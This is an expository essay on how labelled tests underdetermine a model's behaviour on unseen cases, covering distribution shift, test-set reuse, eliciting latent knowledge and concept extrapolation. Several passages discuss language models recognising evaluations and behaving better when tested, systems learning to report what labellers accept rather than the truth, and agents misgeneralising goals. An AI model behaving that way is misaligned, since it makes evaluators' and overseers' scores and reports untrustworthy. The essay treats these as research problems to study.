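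Under D the two drugs don't interact. The second drug raises the pressure by 10 mmHg per dose, whatever else the patient takes, and at a standard dose of each drug this happens to cancel the first drug's effect.

| Patient | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| First drug only | 10·x1 | 10·x1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 (tested) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0 | −10 |
| x1 = 2, x2 = 1 | 0 | 10 |
| x1 = 3, x2 = 1 | 0 | 20 |

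If D is true, a doctor whose patient needs both drugs can raise the dose of the first, and a triple dose will lower the pressure by 20 mmHg. If C is true, no dose of the first drug will help that patient.

D equals C plus 10·x2·(x1 − 1). The term x2·(x1 − 1) is zero for every study patient, because x2 = 0, and for every volunteer, because x1 = 1. The hospital can therefore add x2·(x1 − 1)·g(x) to C, for any g, without changing the fit to the old or the new labels. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 the added term is 2·g(x), which can be any number, so the test determines the answer at one pair of doses but does not determine the interaction.

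Assuming a form for the relation lets us infer more from the result. If fall = 10·x1 + b·x2 + c·x1·x2, the test shows that b + c = −10. Both C (b = 0, c = −10) and D (b = −10, c = 0) satisfy this. Testing eleven more volunteers on a double dose of the first drug and a standard dose of the second would distinguish C from D with 95% reliability, because their predictions differ by 10 mmHg at those doses.

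McCormick gives a similar example from the history of medicine, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved people's health, so the theory passed a real test. But the germ theory predicted the same improvement, and it became convincing only when new evidence separated bad smells from exposure to particular microbes. McCormick recommends that researchers report every explanation that survives a test and the evidence that would rule each one out. For the hospital, that means reporting both C and D.

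### Combinations and features that the test left out

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty on-off features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 combinations. A test with 10,000 labelled cases covers less than 1% of the combinations, even if no two cases are alike.

Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to include all four settings of every pair, so if two particular values always cause a failure together, at least one of the eight will reveal it. A failure that needs three particular values can escape all eight. Measuring the interactions takes more work than detecting a failure. Even if only pairs interact, the relation has 211 unknown numbers (a baseline, 20 single effects and 190 pair effects), so the analyst needs at least 211 different combinations unless they assume that most of the interactions don't exist.

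A test also can't show the effect of a feature that was constant in both training and testing. Suppose that all the study patients and all the volunteers were under 65, so that a column x3 marking older patients is 0 for everyone. The labels then fit any prediction for a 70-year-old, just as they fit any prediction for the second drug before the test. Random assignment doesn't help, because it balances the ages in the two groups but doesn't add older patients. The hospital could recruit older volunteers, but they might all have healthy kidneys. If it also tested patients with kidney disease, some other feature would still be constant.

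This regress has no natural end. Some features, such as the date in Goodman's puzzle, cannot take their future values in any test. In practice, people stop testing when they are willing to assume that the remaining features don't matter. This assumption is often reasonable. For example, nobody expects the colour of a clinic's walls to change what a drug does. To make the assumption easier to check, the hospital can search the training and test rows together for constant columns again and publish the list with the test result.

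### Wearing out a test set

A test set also loses value when analysts use it repeatedly. The earlier figure of 1,337 labels for checking 20 models at once holds only if the analyst fixed all 20 before seeing any scores. If one model's score influences the design of the next, the later models depend on the test labels, and the formula no longer applies.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use a simulation to show how reusing held-out cases can inflate a test score. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features, and labelled every case by a coin toss, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst keeps a feature only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard error in size in each. The analyst then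 builds a classifier from 500 of these features, and it scores over 63% on the same held-out cases.

About 5% of the features, or 500, pass the filter by luck. Their correlations with the held-out labels average about 0.015 in size. Each feature is useless alone, but a classifier that adds up all 500 is right on the held-out cases with probability Φ(0.015·√500) = Φ(0.34), or about 63%. The analyst never trained on these cases in the usual sense and only used them to check which correlations were real.

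Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If a result on the training data roughly matches the held-out result, the program confirms the match and reveals nothing else. If not, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The program can answer an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose a mismatch. In the simulation, it gave a valid estimate of the useless classifier's accuracy.

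Ordinary reuse seems to do much less damage than this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each model type, they tried 30 settings and chose the best one using either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data was split. The ranking of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned this way. They also cite earlier work that collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images were slightly different from the originals, and the models kept roughly the same ranking.

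These results are less reassuring for a benchmark that reports many scores. A developer learns something from a single ranking only when a model sets a new record, but with separate scores for several tasks, many more submissions can be the best at something, and each one reveals a little about the test questions. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the number of test cases needed in the worst case can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions rather than the logarithm. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of programs that passed each question to one of two existing models at random, then combining these programs by majority vote. When the benchmark released task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the combination ranked first on the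 reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the benchmark released only new records in the overall score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

A model may also have seen the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some language models, before any fine-tuning, can reproduce complete test questions with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving these examples no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

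The hospital's test is easier to overfit than most benchmarks because it has so few labels. The average of 11 readings typically differs from the true fall by about 3 mmHg, so a hospital that keeps adjusting its model to match that average will soon be fitting the error.

### Does accuracy on familiar data carry over?

Many researchers would reply that models which do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, so an ordinary held-out score is a good guide. The best-known evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different one. The paper plotted one accuracy against the other, and after a rescaling that stretches both ends of the accuracy scale, the points often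 lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Familiar data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | newly collected photographs of the same kind | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet photographs | newly collected photographs of the same kind | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
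| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | photographs from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | photographs from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

This is strong evidence about which of two models will do better after shifts like these. It doesn't show how well either will do, because the line's slope and height vary from one shift to another, and estimating them requires labelled data from the new distribution. Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. On images of lymph-node tissue from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

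The finding cannot help with the second drug. Relations A, B and C have exactly the same error on familiar patients, so on such a plot they would lie one above another on a vertical line. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe this vertical pattern as a sign that training has not determined the solution. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, here familiar and new data.)

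Using the same tissue images, Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. This pattern disappeared when they plotted only the versions with ten passes and put all the networks on one graph, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets.

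A downward slope can arise when something that helps on familiar data misleads on new data, as the background does in photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Models may rely on such a shortcut even when they don't need it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, trained a classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and added an artificial background feature. The digits alone could separate the training examples perfectly. Yet the more often the background agreed with the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test data with the link reversed. Wrong labels in the training data can also turn the slope negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation on coloured digits was positive with few wrong training labels and negative with many.

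Even a good upward line can hide a large group of cases where the slope is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such groups:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and record which new examples each one gets right.
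2. Choose a subset of the new examples, of a fixed size, that makes the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
3. Check the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the subset.

Across 1,800 models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, performance on familiar X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with performance on all 71,433 images from a new hospital system. On a subset of 55,000 of these images, more than three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset.

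These two figures can both be right because models may differ much more on the remaining images. Suppose one model beats another by 20 percentage points on the remaining 23% of images and loses by 2 points on the 77%. It is still ahead by about 3 points overall, and someone who saw only that average could not tell that most patients are worse off with it.

A search through so many possible subsets is bound to find some odd ones, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The pattern was weaker but still present when one family of network designs was used to select the subset and another to check it. The subsets varied widely in size. For object recognition across artistic styles, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower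 had 250 of 3,929 images. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that had learned from images with text, without training them on these tasks. These models showed positive correlations even on the selected subsets. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that the models are robust, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both familiar.

The two sides of this debate mostly studied different shifts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where new inputs come from a region that training never covered, from *correlation shift*, where a misleading association changes or reverses. The clearest lines come from newly collected photographs and later satellite images, where there is little reason to think such an association reversed. Many of the exceptions involve correlation shift, although one came from differences in how hospitals stain tissue.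 In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) checked leading benchmarks and concluded that most lack the kind of shift that would expose a model's shortcuts. The straight lines may therefore partly reflect which benchmarks researchers chose.

In these terms, the patient on both drugs is an example of a diversity shift, and a patient who switches from the combination tablet to just one of its drugs is an example of a correlation shift. Neither case resembles a newly collected set of photographs, so the hospital has no reason to expect a straight line.

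### Estimating accuracy without labels

The hospital cannot always estimate its model's accuracy from unlabelled new cases, even if new labels are expensive. Suppose the model only predicts whether a patient's pressure will fall by at least 5 mmHg, and it predicts such a fall for every patient given a standard dose of both drugs. Ignoring noise, it is right for all these patients if B is true and wrong for all of them if C is true. The old table and the second clinic's unlabelled records cannot distinguish B from C, so no calculation on them can show whether the accuracy is 100% or 0%.

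*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels for the new cases. Even an analyst who knows the old distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and also the new distribution of inputs, can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if this knowledge, together with the analyst's assumptions, determines how labels depend on inputs there. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

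The usual assumption is covariate shift, where only the inputs change. The analyst can then reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones, giving each a weight of

(how common the input is among new cases) / (how common it was in the old data)

Reweighting the old cases works if they include every kind of new case, a condition Garg and colleagues include in their assumption. The old data has no patients on both drugs, so the denominator is zero and there are no cases to reweight.

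Garg and colleagues' own method uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new cases. If the model is right on 90% of held-out familiar cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If 70% of new cases exceed the same level, it estimates their accuracy at 70%. Across many image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But a model that ignores the second drug is exactly as confident about a patient on both drugs as about one on the first drug alone. The method would therefore estimate the same accuracy as on familiar cases, whatever the second drug does. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts.

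Another approach uses agreement between models, because when accuracy follows a straight line, agreement often follows the same line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this pattern fails when models learn a misleading association. Agreement on new data is then higher than accuracy, presumably because the models make the same mistakes, as the networks trained on Mendel's peas did.

Later work has confirmed these limits. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, for methods that return a set of possible labels, unlabelled new data cannot guarantee useful sets for every class if inputs and labels may shift together in any way. A guarantee is possible if the shift is restricted, for example to covariate shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a monitoring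 system on cases where the relation between input and outcome changed but the inputs did not, and all its warning measures stayed at exactly zero. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on such estimates makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

### When "this is a test" is a feature

Let x4 be 1 if a case is part of a test and 0 if it is part of ordinary use. Every test label has x4 = 1, so test results cannot show the effect of x4. Researchers can vary features such as age or dose in a test, but not x4, because any case they test has x4 = 1 by definition.

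This feature may well matter for the hospital's volunteers. People in a study often take their pills more reliably than they would at home, because someone is checking. The second drug could therefore have a larger effect in the test than in practice.

A model can respond to x4 only if its inputs contain some sign of it. A program that receives two doses gets no such sign, so it gives the same prediction for the same doses in a test and in use. A language model reads whole documents and conversations, and in a test these may look artificial. Since 2025, AI developers have reported in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, that models sometimes recognise an evaluation and mention it in their written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in use.

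More realistic tests are harder to recognize, but a model may still notice signs that the testers missed. Another option is to let the model handle real cases and have people label a random sample afterwards. Those cases do have x4 = 0, but by then the hospital is already relying on the model.

### Looking inside the model

A test shows only what a model does on the inputs tried. Reading the internals of a small model can show much more. If the hospital's linear model has a coefficient of 0 for the second drug and no term for x1·x2, the second drug cannot change its prediction for any patient, at any dose. No finite number of test cases could prove this without knowledge of the model's form. With 20 on-off features, reading the formula could show that a model contains no interactions, while testing for this without the formula would require running the model on all of the about one million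 combinations.

This is information about the model, not about what the drug does. The hospital could already get the model's prediction for a patient on both drugs by entering the doses. It still doesn't know the patient's actual fall in blood pressure, which isn't in the model. Still, a coefficient of 0 shows that the model uses relation A, and a pharmacologist can object to that before anyone relies on the model.

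Reading a large neural network is much harder. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that understanding a model's mechanism could reveal faults that don't show in its answers, since two models can behave identically for very different reasons. But they also show that unseen features cause the same problem inside a network. Suppose that in some set of sentences every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever such a person appears. Here the neuron's activity is the label and, as with the combination tablet, those sentences cannot show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men.

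Interpretations can also fail on new kinds of input. Lee and colleagues cite a study that used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, to find an internal feature linked to refusing requests. The feature came from text formatted as chat, and the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also report that amplifying an internal feature to change a model's behaviour works on some inputs but fails or has side effects on others. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence than a description of a feature alone, because they changed the feature's activity and measured the effect on the model's answers, but they measured it only on the questions they asked.

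Lee and colleagues therefore want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable and reproducible, and to predict behaviour on untested inputs. Such a claim can guide the next test. A sentence about a female doctor should activate the neuron if it responds to doctors, but not if it responds to men. One such sentence can settle the question for that neuron in that context, just as one noise-free reading from a patient on both drugs would for A, B and C.

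## When the right label is unavailable or undefined

Every test so far has assumed that someone can find the correct label. A cuff measures the volunteers' blood pressure, and any reader can tell that a female doctor is not a man. Sometimes nobody can supply the label. It may exist but arrive too late or cost too much to obtain, people may be unable to judge the case, or the concept may have no settled meaning for that case. Each of these leaves the same empty cell in a table, but they call for different responses.

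### Labels that come too late or cost too much

Doctors lower blood pressure mainly to prevent strokes and heart attacks, which may take years to occur. The label "had a stroke within ten years" is clear, and the hospital could eventually record it, but the patient on both drugs needs a prescription now. Other labels would be unethical to collect, as they were for the researchers who would have had to give people aflatoxin.

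Bounds and indirect evidence still apply here because they need no new labels, and a quicker measurement can stand in for the slow one. The hospital already does this when it measures blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. But doctors learned how blood pressure relates to strokes from patients on other drugs, so relying on that link for the second drug is another extrapolation. The second drug might lower blood pressure and still cause strokes in some other way.

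If the label will arrive one day, the hospital can write down its prediction now and score it later. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) mention the discovery of Neptune as a case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Astronomers calculated where Neptune should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet by telescope about one degree from that position. The astronomers had no labels for Neptune, but they trusted their theory of gravity beyond the planets they had seen.

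### Cases that people cannot judge

Friedl and colleagues mainly study the harder problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers cannot check. Researchers call this *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone sends a person all its laser distance measurements. The person cannot interpret them, even though the drone's model may represent the surrounding shapes well.

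This is an unseen-feature problem. Let x5 be 0 if the people who label a case judge it correctly, and 1 if they are mistaken. Suppose the developers are so careful that every training label is correct. Then x5 is 0 throughout, and two relations fit the labels equally well:

- report what is true
- report what the labellers would accept as true

The two relations differ only when x5 = 1. Adding ordinary labels for these cases would make things worse, because they would contain the labellers' mistakes and so favour the second relation.

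Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The same feedback might still produce an honest system, and they show that correct feedback can reward honest answers under some conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals.

A better but more expensive measurement can sometimes supply the right label. If radiologists label scans, a model that learns "tumour" and one that learns "what a radiologist would call a tumour" get the same score except when a tumour is too faint for the radiologists to see. The hospital could check for those tumours by taking tissue samples from some patients. But Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

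Remedies often assume that the missing label is available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses agents that learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Its method assumes that developers can train the agent in situations where the two goals differ and reward it reliably there, although they don't need to know in advance which situations those are. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

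### Plus and quus

A faint tumour is there whether or not anyone can see it, but some questions may not have a right answer. The best-known puzzle about this comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it in detail.

Suppose you have never done a calculation with a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

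x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If you meant the other function rather than plus, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions. The sceptic grants you perfect memory of everything you have said and thought, and still asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

The "plus" problem resembles Goodman's "grue", except that waiting doesn't help with "plus", because the question is what your earlier use of the word committed you to. An emerald will have some colour after time t, and somebody can look at it then. Relations A, B and C also disagree about something real, because the patient's blood pressure will fall by some amount.

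One reply to Kripke's sceptic is that you were always disposed to answer 125, but the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for you to handle. A disposition also describes only what you would answer, which may be a mistake, and the question was what you ought to answer. Another reply is that plus is simpler, but people seem to know what they mean without first working out which hypothesis about their past behaviour is simplest.

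David Lewis argued that adding is a more natural thing to mean, because it treats large and small numbers alike while "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other philosophers hold that meaning plus is a basic fact, which nobody can explain in simpler terms. Kripke himself called the conclusion that words have no meaning "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to keep talking about meaning without the kind of fact the sceptic demands.

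The puzzle matters less to a model developer for addition than for other concepts, because people agree on 125 and the developer can collect as many labels for large sums as the model needs. It matters more for new cases on which people disagree or have never had to decide. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, Armstrong gives the example of temperature. The old idea of hot and cold days has developed into at least two modern concepts, and neither is the one correct continuation: a quantity in physics, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the sensation that neuroscientists study. He also mentions the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The original words did not settle that extension, so people had to argue for it and adopt it.

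### Could a procedure extend concepts safely by itself?

An *ontology* is a way of sorting things into categories. LessWrong's *Ontology* page gives the example of two people who have nearly the same idea of what counts as a chair. An AI system might sort the world quite differently. In February 2022, a group of AI alignment researchers wrote on the same site that they suspected no procedure could automatically and safely find human concepts inside such a system from a limited set of examples. They tried to show this by assuming that such a procedure exists.

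Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. The procedure learns from these cases and makes two promises. It is *safe*, meaning that it never answers yes when the correct answer is no. It is also *helpful*, meaning that it answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set. (Without the second promise, a procedure could be safe by always answering no.) Then:

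1. Run the procedure on the easy cases. It answers yes to some new case.
2. Because the procedure is safe, that answer is correct, so add the case and its label to the easy set.
3. Run the procedure again on the larger set. It must now answer yes to another new case.
4. Repeat. As long as the procedure keeps its promises, this can end only when there is nothing left to add.

The procedure searches the internal calculations of a trained neural network or similar model, so the argument also assumes that someone can always train a model whose calculations contain what the next step needs.

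The rest of the argument is informal. Some possible cases are so strange that people would have to revise their concepts, and they would do so according to what they care about. A procedure that got all of these cases right would therefore need a lot of information about human values. The easy cases included only factual questions, so it is unclear where that information would come from. The researchers concluded that no procedure could fulfill both promises if it learned only from a limited set of easy cases.

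Their best example is an operation that turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve, because the molecules of living things come in left- and right-handed forms and a mirrored dog could not digest any food on Earth. If you had asked only "Is the dog healthy?", you would not want the answer to be yes. If the same operation were applied to the diamond, it would still be in the vault and its owner would have lost nothing.

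Mirroring is an unseen feature, in the sense used for the hospital. It is 0 in every easy case, for both dogs and diamonds, so the labels don't show that it matters for one and not the other. Because moving or rotating the dog is harmless, a rule that ignores simple geometric changes would fit the examples well.

The example is less clearly about values than it seems. Whether the mirrored dog can live on ordinary food is a question of biochemistry, and a system with enough information about chemistry could predict that the dog would starve. Deciding whether this makes the dog unhealthy is a value judgment. One could also say that the dog is perfectly healthy and needs mirrored dog food.

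### Objections to the argument

Several readers objected that repetition cannot create information. If two worlds share the same labelled easy cases but differ on one new case, a safe procedure must answer no to that case in both, because it cannot tell the worlds apart, just as the hospital cannot tell B from C. The researchers replied that this argument would also rule out ordinary learning, since labels for cats and dogs could always have meant something else. That reply seems weak here, because this procedure is supposed never to be wrong, which is not required of ordinary learning.

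Another version of the objection uses Bayes' rule. A learner that has updated correctly on the easy cases has already used all the information in them, so labels it generates itself add nothing. The researchers accepted this limit but answered that the repetitions might just be the intermediate steps of one long calculation, which leaves open how much information the easy cases contain. Their answer is fair. A procedure that knew a curve belonged to the family a·sin x + b·cos x could extend it step by step indefinitely from two exact readings without creating any information, though its knowledge of the family would have to come from somewhere other than those readings.

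The paradox also depends on treating the procedure's guesses as being as reliable as the original labels. Suppose each new label has an independent 99% chance of being right. After 100 rounds, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and after 500 rounds it is below 1%. If confidence falls with each step, the paradox disappears, because confidence eventually becomes too low to justify another label.

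The researchers suggested training several models and accepting a case only if they all accept it. If two models each wrongly accept 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both wrongly accept only 1 case in 10,000. But models trained on the same easy cases may make the same errors, as the networks trained on Mendel's peas did. The researchers proposed giving each model a different kind of data, such as video, laser measurements or sound. This might help with errors that come from one sensor, but it would not help with the mirrored dog, because no easy case includes a mirrored animal in any kind of data.

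A procedure can also keep improving forever without reaching every case. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy cases are short essays in simple language. One "improvement" is to delete a blank space from the end of an essay and then judge it as before. Each round handles essays with one more blank space at the end, so the procedure improves every round without learning anything about astrology. The researchers agreed that they might need a much stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases each round, though such a guarantee is also much harder to believe. If each round solved half of the remaining cases, ten rounds would leave about 0.1%.

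A last group of objections concerns ambiguity. The argument begins by setting aside cases in which the question has no clear answer, such as a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. One reader pointed out that it later includes cases whose answers depend on how people would revise their concepts. If those cases were excluded too, a procedure could answer the remaining questions without knowing people's values. This objection is probably the strongest, because the puzzle about where the values came from depends on those cases.

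Others suggested that a safe procedure could answer the clear cases and leave the rest open. The researchers replied that deciding which cases to leave open also requires knowledge of values. A system that refuses to judge mirrored dogs but accepts rotated ones already reflects a good understanding of what matters to a dog's owner. A system that refused to judge anything that differed in any way from the clear cases would never extend the concept.

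The researchers acknowledged that they had no formal proof of impossibility and that either half of their argument could be wrong. Still, the repetition argument shows how much a promise of perfect safety outside the easy cases would require, and the simpler argument about two worlds already gives a good reason to doubt such a promise.

### Declining to answer

A system can at least decline to answer when the relations that fit its labels disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines the region of disagreement as the set of inputs on which at least two of the candidate relations give different answers. The CAL algorithm, from 1994, requests labels only in that region. The hospital could decline to answer for inputs in the same region.

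For the patients in question, the relations give these falls in mmHg:

| Patient | A | B | C | Widest gap | Do all three predict less than 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0.2 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 5 | yes |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | yes |
| x1 = 2, x2 = 1 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 35 | no |

A and B differ by 15·x2, so all three relations agree exactly only when x2 = 0. If the hospital declines to answer whenever they disagree, it avoids mistakes about the second drug by declining for every patient who takes it, and answers only for patients like those in the study. If it tolerates a gap of 5 mmHg, it can answer for patients on a standard dose of the first drug and up to a fifth of a dose of the second.

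The hospital can answer more often if it asks only what the decision requires. Suppose a fall of 30 mmHg or more is dangerous. A, B and C predict very different falls for a standard dose of both drugs, but all three predictions are below 30 mmHg, so the hospital can rule out that danger if one of the three is true. For a double dose of the first drug with a standard dose of the second, it has to decline to answer.

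Agreement among the candidates is only as reliable as the list of candidates. A relation in which the second drug adds 40 mmHg per dose also fits the study, and adding it to the list removes the agreement about a standard dose of both drugs. If the list is unrestricted, every patient on the second drug is in the region of disagreement. The hospital therefore still needs someone to justify the list, just as it needed someone to justify a limit on the slope.

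Declining also leaves patients without a prediction, which an accuracy score may not show. If 5% of new patients take both drugs and the hospital declines for all of them, its accuracy on the rest can be 100%. The hospital should report the share of patients it declined next to that figure.

Declining to predict is safe only if the default action is safe, because the doctor still has to decide what to do. Suppose that a larger fall in blood pressure is better for this patient, and that the doctor, lacking a prediction, withholds the second drug. The fall is then 10 mmHg whichever relation is true, and if B is true, the patient misses a further 15 mmHg. If the doctor had prescribed the second drug and C were true, the patient would have lost the 10 mmHg that the first drug provides. By this measure, the worst result of withholding the drug is a loss of 15 mmHg, compared with 10 mmHg for prescribing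 it. If there is a risk of fainting, the comparison could go the other way.

### Keeping several candidates

A system can work out the rival extensions instead of declining at once. Armstrong and his colleagues call this approach *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. The approach addresses *model splintering*, in which the concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes.

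In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the problem with an old story, probably untrue, about a neural network that the Pentagon trained to find tanks hidden in forests. The photographs with tanks were all taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Leask and colleagues recreated this by fine-tuning a pretrained image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training examples perfectly but failed on new pictures in which brightness and tanks no longer went together.

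Their algorithm then used unlabelled new pictures to find a second classifier that also fits the original labels. A person compares the two classifiers by looking at the pictures on which they disagree most strongly. One classifies a bright forest as a tank and the other detects a tank in the dark, so two pictures are enough to see which is right. The demonstration is easy to follow, but Leask and colleagues show sample pictures rather than accuracy figures and do not explain the algorithm.

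The unlabelled pictures limit the number of rivals worth considering. In the podcast interview, Armstrong describes images of a 0 above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. A person sees two features that predict the label, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts it, so there are hundreds of possible extensions. The useful distinction is between upper and lower if the new images include a 0 above a 1, and between left and right if they include digits made of two mismatched halves. Similarly, the second clinic's records give the hospital a reason to consider rivals that differ in x2.

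Later experiments had mixed results. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place and the agent received no rewards. The algorithm explored 50 of these levels and produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go right".

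| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent was hardly better than one that always moved right, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The agent that pursued both goals did better without any new label. The last agent needed one answer from a person, who looked at two images and picked the one that should earn a reward. These gains come from only one game and a proprietary algorithm. None of the four agents had trained with rewards on the new levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 28% was due to a wrong goal and how much to monsters and lava.

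In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that two published methods of this kind, DivDis and D-BAT, each work best with a particular kind of unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the misleading feature was unrelated to the correct label in those data. D-BAT, which rewards disagreement directly, did best when the misleading feature always pointed to the wrong label. Outside these conditions, a method's accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points. Switching from the best pretrained network to the second best could lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

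Without labels, a developer cannot know how the misleading feature relates to the correct answer in the new data. Generating more than two candidates did not noticeably help. Benoit and colleagues call finding the right candidate the most critical step, and Armstrong said on the podcast that it is harder than choosing among the candidates.

### When the candidates want opposite things

The agent that pursued both goals did well because the goals were compatible. It could pick up the coin and then go right. Armstrong suggests combining goals cautiously by adding the logarithms of an outcome's scores on each goal. An outcome that does terribly on one goal then gets a low total, however well it does on the others.

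Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a case in which this fails. Suppose you want a high bank balance. That wish could extend to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Your behaviour so far fits both goals. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two goals are exact opposites, and no action is good by both.

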